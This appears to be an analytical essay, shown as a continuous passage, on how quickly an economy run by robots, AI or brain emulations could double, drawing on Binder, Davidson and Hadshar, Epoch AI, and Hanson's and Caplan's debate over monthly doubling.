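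Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels of oil, out of the 1.5 trillion that companies can still recover. At today's level of technology, a fivefold expansion would need more oil than exists. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

The economy would probably have to switch to electricity within its first few doublings. The main estimate accounts for this only partly, by doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel production. When Binder models the switch directly, growth in emergency operation falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, even at the lower costs projected for 2030 and before accounting for production lags. The batteries hold four hours of power, which would not last through a night. The doubling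 time is therefore probably closer to two years than to one, as Binder acknowledges, unless solar power or storage gets much cheaper.

Electricity is so important because power generation is slow to replace itself. In a version of the economy that runs on today's solar panels, Binder finds that power generation takes 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to replace itself. By the same measure, machine tools take 29 days, and iron and steel take 19 days. Like the power plants in the two-industry example, solar power limits how fast the economy can grow. The limit is 0.64 per year, and the whole economy grows at 0.48 per year.

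Better solar panels could raise that ceiling a great deal. Today's panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. Binder designed a system around thin plastic film that lasts one year, with iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometers long. It would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it. The system could double in 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time to build them.

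That figure is a limit on energy alone, and the design depends on unproven parts. Manufacturers do not yet make its type of solar cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. If energy were cheap, other inputs would also soon limit growth. In a fossil-fueled version of the economy that grows at 1.15 per year, making all energy free raises growth only to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit.

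### What production lags cost

A factory produces nothing until it is finished. In Hanson's model, a constant construction delay leaves long-run growth unchanged. But when machines build machines with constant returns, a delay lowers growth permanently, because each generation of equipment can't be built until the one before it is finished.

Suppose equipment K makes new equipment at a rate r, and each new piece starts working after a lag of τ years. The equipment that starts working today comes from the smaller stock of τ years ago:

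change in K at time t = r × K at time (t − τ)

If K grows at a steady rate g, then the stock τ years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(gτ). Growth is therefore g = r / e^(gτ), or:

r = g × e^(gτ)

To grow at rate g despite a lag of τ, the economy needs machines productive enough that it would grow at g × e^(gτ) without the lag. For a given g, lengthening the lag by one doubling time of the economy doubles this required no-lag rate.

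| Target doubling time | Rate required with no lag | 1-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 3.5 | 11 | 44 |

Better machines eventually stop helping much. An economy whose machines could grow at 1 per year without a lag grows at 0.70 with a six-month lag. Making the machines ten times as productive raises growth to 2.7, and another tenfold improvement raises it only to 5.7. At that point, shortening the lag raises growth more than improving the machines does.

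Binder assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The lag is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout the project rather than all at the start, so a six-month lag means a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and robot crews could work at night. The assumption is reasonable for an economy that already has plenty of construction robots, but optimistic for the first few years.

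### Starting from today's economy

The economy can grow at the maximum rate only once it has the right mix of industries. America now has far too many shops and offices, and far too few machine-tool factories, to grow that fast. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest way to reach the right mix while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity takes much longer, since power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder treats electricity output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years. With a saving rate of 30 percent and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

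Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up the transition, because the machinery industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings. Tearing down existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most. Most of the surplus capital is housing, which is occupied and poorly suited to use as factories.

Because a fully automated sector grows exponentially, starting with a much smaller investment delays economic growth relatively little. In a simpler version of the model, if investors put 13 percent of national output a year into a separate, fully automated sector, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent a year, it doubles in about twelve.

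These are the fastest possible transitions, because they assume a planner who knows exactly which industries to expand. Real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others, and Binder notes that they may also hesitate at first. But by the time full automation is possible, the economy will probably contain more robots and data centers than it did in 2017.

### Cheaper recipes, including old ones

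The estimates are cautious in one respect because they assume companies keep using their 2017 production methods. Companies chose those methods when labor was expensive and financing was cheap, so they bought durable machines that save labor. In an automated economy, labor costs about 8 percent of what it did, while tying up money in equipment is very costly. The third part of the series covers how much faster the economy could grow if companies adapted their methods to these costs without inventing anything new.

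Binder's safest change is to remove what exists only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and personnel departments. With short production lags, this gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year. Three further changes raise it to between 1.3 and 1.4: running every plant closer to the standard of the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labor per machine. The gain from using more labor is uncertain because it depends on σ.

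Old production methods provide a separate test because companies used them. Binder applied the free-labor calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Manufacturers got richer by giving each worker more machinery, so each ton of steel now takes more machinery to make. If robots are cheap, a 1947-style steel mill with many workers and simple equipment may be the better choice.

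Binder then allowed each good to be made by the cheapest method from any of five different years. With only the goods that are easiest to compare across years, and no offices, growth reaches 1.12 per year. With all 97 comparable goods and several of the other changes, it reaches 1.7 to 1.8. Binder's central estimate of growth with existing and past methods is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

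The lower end of that range has much better support. Electricity is the same product today as it was in 1947, but goods like machinery have changed, so Binder has to compare their inflation-adjusted sales. Any error in that adjustment could make an old method look cheaper than it was. Binder also did not recalculate the cost of poorer mines and scarcer oil for the new mix of methods.

### Two quicker estimates

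Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar doubling time without tracing supply chains. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. If each new factory started work immediately, manufacturing capital would double in about 1.4 years. Part of that output now pays for labor, but automated factories could run at night and AI could manage them better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

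Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate uses a method they trust less. It starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so the robot pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because manufacturers expect to use the factory for many years. If the number of robots doubles every year, most of the factories have to be new too. Counting the cost of those factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. If AI engineers work for free, it falls back to about one year.

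The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the calculation based on manufacturing data. Both approaches also use the same kind of official figures for the value of capital.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate afterward as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. They guess that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the number of robots in the model becomes infinite after about six years. This hyperbolic growth has to stop somewhere. They suggest two rough guides to the limit on its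 speed: rat populations, which can double in six weeks in good conditions, and fruit fly populations, which can double in days.

Davidson and Hadshar's long-range projection is much less reliable than the one-year figure because it extends the learning curve until robot production has grown a billionfold, far beyond the range of the data. They also acknowledge that factories or other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

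### How fast robot production is growing

Actual robot production is small and growing unevenly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, give these estimates:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
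| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is weak evidence of how fast production will grow in the future. Factories can easily double production when they make only a few thousand units, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, have the slowest growth in the table.

Much stronger demand would make robot production grow faster. Denain and Rivière looked at tanks, fighter planes and synthetic rubber in the Second World War, and at drones and artillery shells since the invasion of Ukraine. From the most comparable cases, they estimate that a similar surge in demand would let production of established robot types double every 10 to 16 months. That is close to Binder's long-run rate, although wartime governments could convert whole industries.

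New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030.

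Binder's transition model has about 20 million robots in use around its fourth year, which is roughly compatible with the Epoch AI estimate. That estimate may be too low for an automated economy, because it assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't yet help build other robots.

### Would chipmaking slow everything down?

Advanced chip factories are among the most complicated things people build, and they depend on machines that very few companies can make. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip production might not grow much faster over a decade. In that scenario people still do the physical work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes an economy in which robots also mine the materials and build and operate the chip factories.

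If robots can do all of that, a long lag is easier to overcome in a small industry than in a large one. An economy growing at 0.59 per year becomes 3.3 times as large in two years. If chips take two years longer to produce than other goods, the chip industry has to start making 3.3 times as many chips as the economy needs at the time. Data centers make up only half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so that economy could support the extra production. Faster growth would make this much harder. If the economy doubled every three months, a two-year lag would require the industry to start making 256 times as many chips as the economy needs at the time.

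The larger uncertainty is how much computing a worker needs. If the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, as Trammell and Korinek estimate, Binder's 20 million robots would need around twice as many chips. At its recent growth rate, the industry could supply them within about a year. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, chips would be the main limit for years, whatever robot bodies cost.

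Input-output tables can't settle how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself. They combine the most advanced chips with much simpler ones, and America imports most of the advanced ones. A shortage of a single machine used only to make advanced chips would not show up in the industry average.

### What dollar figures can hide

Measuring goods in dollars does not by itself distort a von Neumann growth rate. If the price of steel doubled, the value of steel output and of every industry's steel purchases would both double, leaving the calculated rate unchanged. The distortion comes when one industry sells different goods at different prices, because the tables treat a dollar spent on any of them as buying the same physical product. Dividing the economy into more industries reduces this problem and has so far raised the estimated American free-labor rate, from 0.54 with 45 industries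 to 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. But even finer tables could reveal bottlenecks that the averages conceal.

A more serious concern is that Binder values existing equipment after depreciation, while a fast-growing economy would consist almost entirely of new equipment at full price. This makes no difference if machines lose productive capacity as fast as they lose value, but many old machines work nearly as well as new ones. In the extreme case, where today's equipment has lost half its value and none of its capacity, a new economy would need twice as much capital for the same output and would grow roughly half as fast. Binder's estimate seems likely to overstate growth, though by less than this, and the same error would affect Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing estimate.

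The growth rates measure physical output, such as steel, machinery and electricity. Binder does not convert them into national income, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

Some of the work may also still need people. Binder calculates that if people have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people, because everyone can move to those tasks. If production doubles every 14 months, that takes about five years, and Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

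## What monthly doublings would require

Binder's central estimate for an economy that uses existing and past production methods is a doubling every four to eight months. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson assumes that an economy run by brain emulations doubles every month. It would grow faster than ours because competition is stronger, computers matter more and, above all, factories can make workers as fast as they make other capital.

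Those reasons don't imply a particular doubling time, and in the main example of Hanson's own growth model, the economy doubles only every 18 months. The monthly figure comes from two rougher estimates, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a critical review on Econlib. Hanson estimates that today's manufacturing technology could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. He also extrapolates from past jumps in growth to a doubling time of one week to one month. He picks one month as a concrete figure for the rest of the book.

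### The pattern of past eras

World output has grown at three very different speeds, according to the figures Hanson gives in IEEE Spectrum.

| Era | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |

Hanson writes that another 60- to 250-fold jump in the growth rate would make the economy double every week to month. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The world economy now takes 20 to 23 years to double, which would give one month to four and a half months.

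The faster range probably comes from an older paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One curve simply adds four exponentials, the last of which doubles every 15 years. The other, which Hanson prefers, joins three exponentials with the CES formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old era's output, y is the new era's, and a small value of a makes the change gradual. Hanson estimates that a is only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. On this reading, the industrial era's true doubling time is 6.3 years, and the economy has been doubling only every 15 years because it is still in a long transition. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of nine days to five and a half weeks, which is close to Hanson's week to a month.

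Growth since then has not followed the preferred curve. In the May 2000 version of the paper, the industrial term overtakes the farming term in 2020. When the two terms are equal, output grows at the average of their rates, which are 11 percent a year for industry and almost zero for farming. World growth should therefore have been about 5.5 percent in 2020 and risen slowly after that, but the International Monetary Fund measured 3.5 percent for 2025. A doubling time of 15 or 20 years is a safer starting point than 6.3 years.

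The two curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but they give very different estimates of the next doubling time. Hanson uses each earlier jump in turn to estimate the next one. The preferred curve gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, while the simple sum gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two longest times arise because the sum needs an extra stage between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret. He first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which gave a range of one month to four years.

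Hanson also tested both curves on data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred curve predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late.

### Two jumps are a very small sample

Suppose the logarithms of such jumps follow a normal distribution, and the jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold are two random draws from it. The standard prediction formula then gives an 80 percent chance that the next jump lies between 2.7-fold and 5,500-fold. If the doubling time before the jump is 15 years, the doubling time after it would be between five and a half years and one day. A month is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but two past jumps are too few to rule out a year.

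Hanson adds a third jump by treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier era. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth in the era of human hunters was about 150 times as fast. Hanson acknowledges that brain size isn't directly comparable to economic output. Also, people notice a new era only when growth changes enormously, so a list of eras leaves out smaller changes. Including them would suggest a smaller next jump.

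The early data are thin too. The economic historian Brad De Long built the output series from population estimates, and the doubling time for hunters depends on two estimates of population before 10,000 BCE. The eras also vary in length, measured by how much the economy grew. If the industrial era had ended after as much growth as the farming or hunting era, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

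Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, as in Kremer's account, where more people produce more ideas. There would then be no separate eras to compare, and past growth would suggest ever-faster growth rather than any particular steady rate. Hanson found that the best simple curve of this kind, a hyperbola, had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. That counts against the simplest version of continuous acceleration, though the hyperbola has far fewer adjustable parameters than the curves that fit better.

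In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. He sees no strong reason why successive eras should follow a regular pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He thinks it matters little which reading is right, since both leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. One modeler of long-run growth was more pessimistic about the data, writing in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that they are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to verbal debate.

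History therefore supports a weaker claim than Hanson's. Growth has sped up enormously before, so it could do so again. The historical record does not show whether the economy would then double in a week, a month or a year.

### From a printer to a whole economy

Hanson's other estimate starts with a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. If something else made the remaining half just as fast, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the remaining half took ten times as long, copying would take 33 days. Hanson concludes from this that today's manufacturing technology can copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

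The step from one printer to all of manufacturing is the weak part of the argument. The calculation leaves out the equipment that makes the plastic, the electricity and the parts the printer can't print. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives longer replication times for larger systems: one to three months for 3D printers, and months to a year for a machine shop or industrial park. A 100-ton Moon factory that NASA designed in the 1980s would have taken a year to copy itself. These figures are rough, and several are for machines nobody has built.

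The time capital takes to pay for itself gives a stricter test. If owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, the growth rate is one divided by the payback time. Monthly doubling is a growth rate of 8.3 per year, so:

payback time = 1 / 8.3 = 0.12 years, or 44 days

For capital to double every 30 days, it must pay for itself in an average of 44 days. Payback can take longer than doubling because each new machine starts producing before the whole stock has paid for itself. The average covers all capital, including power plants, buildings and the copied workers themselves. In the copied-worker economy, the average payback time is 25 months.

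Payback times along a supply chain add up, as they did for the machine shops and power plants. A printer that copies itself in 33 days would leave only 11 days for the rest of the supply chain, so all the mines, power plants, chemical works, trucks and buildings that supply it could be worth no more than 11 days of its output.

A production lag of one month halves the time in which capital must pay for itself, to 22 days. Longer lags shorten that time much more, even if they affect only a small share of capital. Suppose buildings make up a tenth of all capital and take six months to come into use, while everything else takes one month. Even the newest buildings in use would then have been started when the economy was one sixty-fourth of its present size, and capital would, on average, have to pay for itself in about five days.

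An economy of emulations would at least need a narrower range of goods. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what the emulations would produce, Hanson replied in the comments that they would mostly make what they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. *The AI Industrial Explosion* already allows for the loss of most consumer industries, because the fastest-growing economy in Binder's tables makes hardly any consumer goods. The paper's central estimate of 1 to 2 per year means a payback time of six months to a year, which is four to eight times too long for monthly doubling. Emulations also need a great deal of energy, and the energy industry is one of the slowest to reproduce itself.

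### Six premises

The baseline economy can double every month if the assumptions are favorable enough. Copies must be able to do every job, and each must cost only five days of a person's wages. Returns to scale must be constant, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between equipment and workers must be one. New capital must start work at once, and owners must reinvest all output. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time.

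| Premise | If instead | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All six hold | | 1 month |
| Complete substitution | People keep tasks that earn 10 percent of income, and σ between tasks is 0.3 | 1 month at first, but output stalls near 18 times its original level |
| Near-constant returns | Land earns 20 percent of income | 5 weeks at first, 11 weeks after seven months |
| Cheap copies | A copy costs 38 days of wages | 4 months |
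| Easy substitution for equipment | σ is 0.5 | 10 months |
| Short lags | Capital takes six months to start work | 3.4 months |
| High reinvestment | Owners reinvest 24 percent of output | 4.2 months |

**Complete substitution** is the premise that matters most, because fast growth could end altogether if it fails. The evidence for it is indirect because nobody has emulated a human brain, and physical jobs would also need good robots. Ordinary automation has been discouragingly slow. At the pace Jones and Tonetti found for American business, halving the number of tasks done by people takes about 40 years. Incomplete substitution would matter less if people were needed only to make consumer goods.

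The evidence for near-constant returns is better, at least over a short period. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If land earned 5 percent, growth would fall by half only after the capital stock had doubled 20 times. Physical space would run out sooner. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an economy that doubled monthly at today's efficiency would cover all habitable land with buildings in under seven months. In a little over a year, its energy use would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, so returns would need to stay near constant only that long. But even one year of monthly doubling would require big gains in efficiency or a move into space.

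At an average wage of $70,000, five days of pay is about $960, which would have to buy the computing, the body if there is one, and a share of the data center. Binder's estimates for computing and robot bodies average about 38 days of wages if half of all jobs need a body. That figure could be much higher or lower because the brain's computing power is uncertain. Robots should be cheaper than Binder assumes if factories make billions of them.

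The best published estimates of σ, between 0.3 and 0.6, count against the fourth premise. At σ = 0.5, even an economy with free copies would need equipment that produces about eight times as much per dollar. That would take 160 years at the baseline's rate of technological progress, 1.33 percent a year, though copied researchers might shorten that time considerably.

Some forecasters expect very small machines to make faster doubling possible. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to double in about a year. They expect the fastest growth in a later, third stage, when nanotechnology arrives, and think the amount of physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks. Freitas and Merkle expect machines a meter or more across to take months or years to copy themselves, while molecular machines might take about 1,000 seconds. They compared 126 species and nine real or proposed machines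 and found that copying time rises with the fourth root of mass. On that trend, something that copies itself in a month weighs about half a gram. The trend is only a loose guide, because it comes mostly from living things and 3D printers are already about ten times faster than it predicts.

The evidence for short lags is weak, since even a quickly built car plant took about half a year. Hanson expects modular buildings that go up quickly and don't last as long as ours, but no one has yet shown that an entire supply chain can expand with lags of a few weeks.

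High reinvestment is the best supported of the six premises, provided the other five hold. At such a high return, owners with ordinary preferences would still reinvest enough for the economy to double about every two months at worst. If the return were lower, they would have much less reason to reinvest.

Several premises could easily fail together, and the effects would compound. Suppose a copy costs 38 days of wages, σ is 0.5, capital takes three months to start work, and owners reinvest half of output. The economy then doubles every 2.6 years. That is still growth of 27 percent a year, about eight times the world economy's current rate.

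### Why faster minds add little

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, but he calls it a myth that the economy would therefore speed up about as much. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much.

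A firm with enough hardware for 1,000 emulations at human speed can instead run one emulation 1,000 times as fast. Either way, it pays for the same computing and gets the same number of hours of thought per year. The amount of labor in the production function and its unit cost stay the same, so the growth rate doesn't change.

Running emulations faster offers one direct saving, on memory. A fast emulation needs about as much memory as a slow one because each stores a single brain. If memory made up half the cost of an emulation at human speed, running it 1,000 times as fast would cut the cost of an hour of thought nearly in half. In the copied-worker economy, halving the cost of a copy raises output per dollar of capital by 59 percent. That gain would be substantial but far less than thousandfold, and it would be smaller if fast emulations also needed faster and more expensive memory.

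Faster thinking can also shorten delays. One fast engineer can finish in an afternoon a long chain of reasoning that 1,000 ordinary engineers couldn't divide among themselves. If planning a factory takes a year and building it takes another, instant planning would cut the delay in half. The building time would remain, because faster thinking doesn't make concrete set sooner. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-month doubling would seem to take 83 years, leaving plenty of time to plan each new factory.

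Fast minds would be more useful with fast machines. Hanson suggests that an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would naturally control a body about a millimeter tall, because smaller limbs can move back and forth faster. Freitas and Merkle describe a similar expectation for factories, that a machine of a given design copies itself proportionally faster as its parts get smaller. Growth would then come from much better equipment, with fast minds needed to run it.

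### Caplan's objections

Hanson's colleague Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it. Zoning rules alone could be enough to stop it, and even the most favorable governments have many other regulations, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. Natural resources and good locations would run short. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. A few days later, he wrote on Econlib that the economy will never double in a single year, whatever happens with AI.

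In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation may delay an emulation economy in the same way, and the book is mainly about what happens afterward. Hanson also asked whether the obstacles could last when removing them might let one city or nation quickly dominate the world.

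Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks," because bigger and faster changes run into more obstacles. This is a good objection to monthly doubling, since each doubling needs as much new capital as the economy has ever accumulated, and any input that lags behind soon limits the growth of everything else. People had thousands of years to solve such problems in the past, so history provides little evidence about whether they could be solved every few weeks.

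The objection gives much less support to Caplan's claim that the growth rate would not even double. Binder's figure for potential growth is 0.56 per year at current working hours, after paying for robots and computing. If permits delayed every piece of new capital in such an economy by two years, it would still double about every 2.3 years with full reinvestment. The delays would have to average about 37 years to hold growth to 6 percent a year. Bans on building could also keep growth that low, as could tasks that only people can perform.

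Hanson's point about competition also has limits. A city that produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled its production every month would match the rest of the world in about ten months if output elsewhere stayed constant. But it would need the whole supply chain within its borders. If it imported copper, chips or machine tools, it could grow no faster than its suppliers once it had bought most of what they made. Several large countries would therefore probably have to allow the expansion.

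Caplan's other main argument was that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a forecast like Hanson's should start with a probability near zero, and a few weak arguments can't raise it much. He put the chance that emulations would lead to monthly doubling at one in a million at most. He thought Hanson was mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed to handle. Hanson replied that the near-zero figure was only an intuition and that Caplan would probably have given similar odds to manned flight in 1850, though Caplan pointed out that people were already flying by then.

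In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that the growth rate had twice jumped more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. That history makes it hard to defend an estimate of one in a million for the chance of any very large jump. It is weaker evidence for monthly doublings, which also require six premises that are unevenly supported today. Erdil and Besiroglu take a more moderate view than either estimate. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but think high confidence is unwarranted while the strength of regulation and the physical bottlenecks remain uncertain.

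Caplan predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. The survey Davidson cited suggests Caplan may be right about their opinion, though it included no question about what would happen if firms could copy workers.
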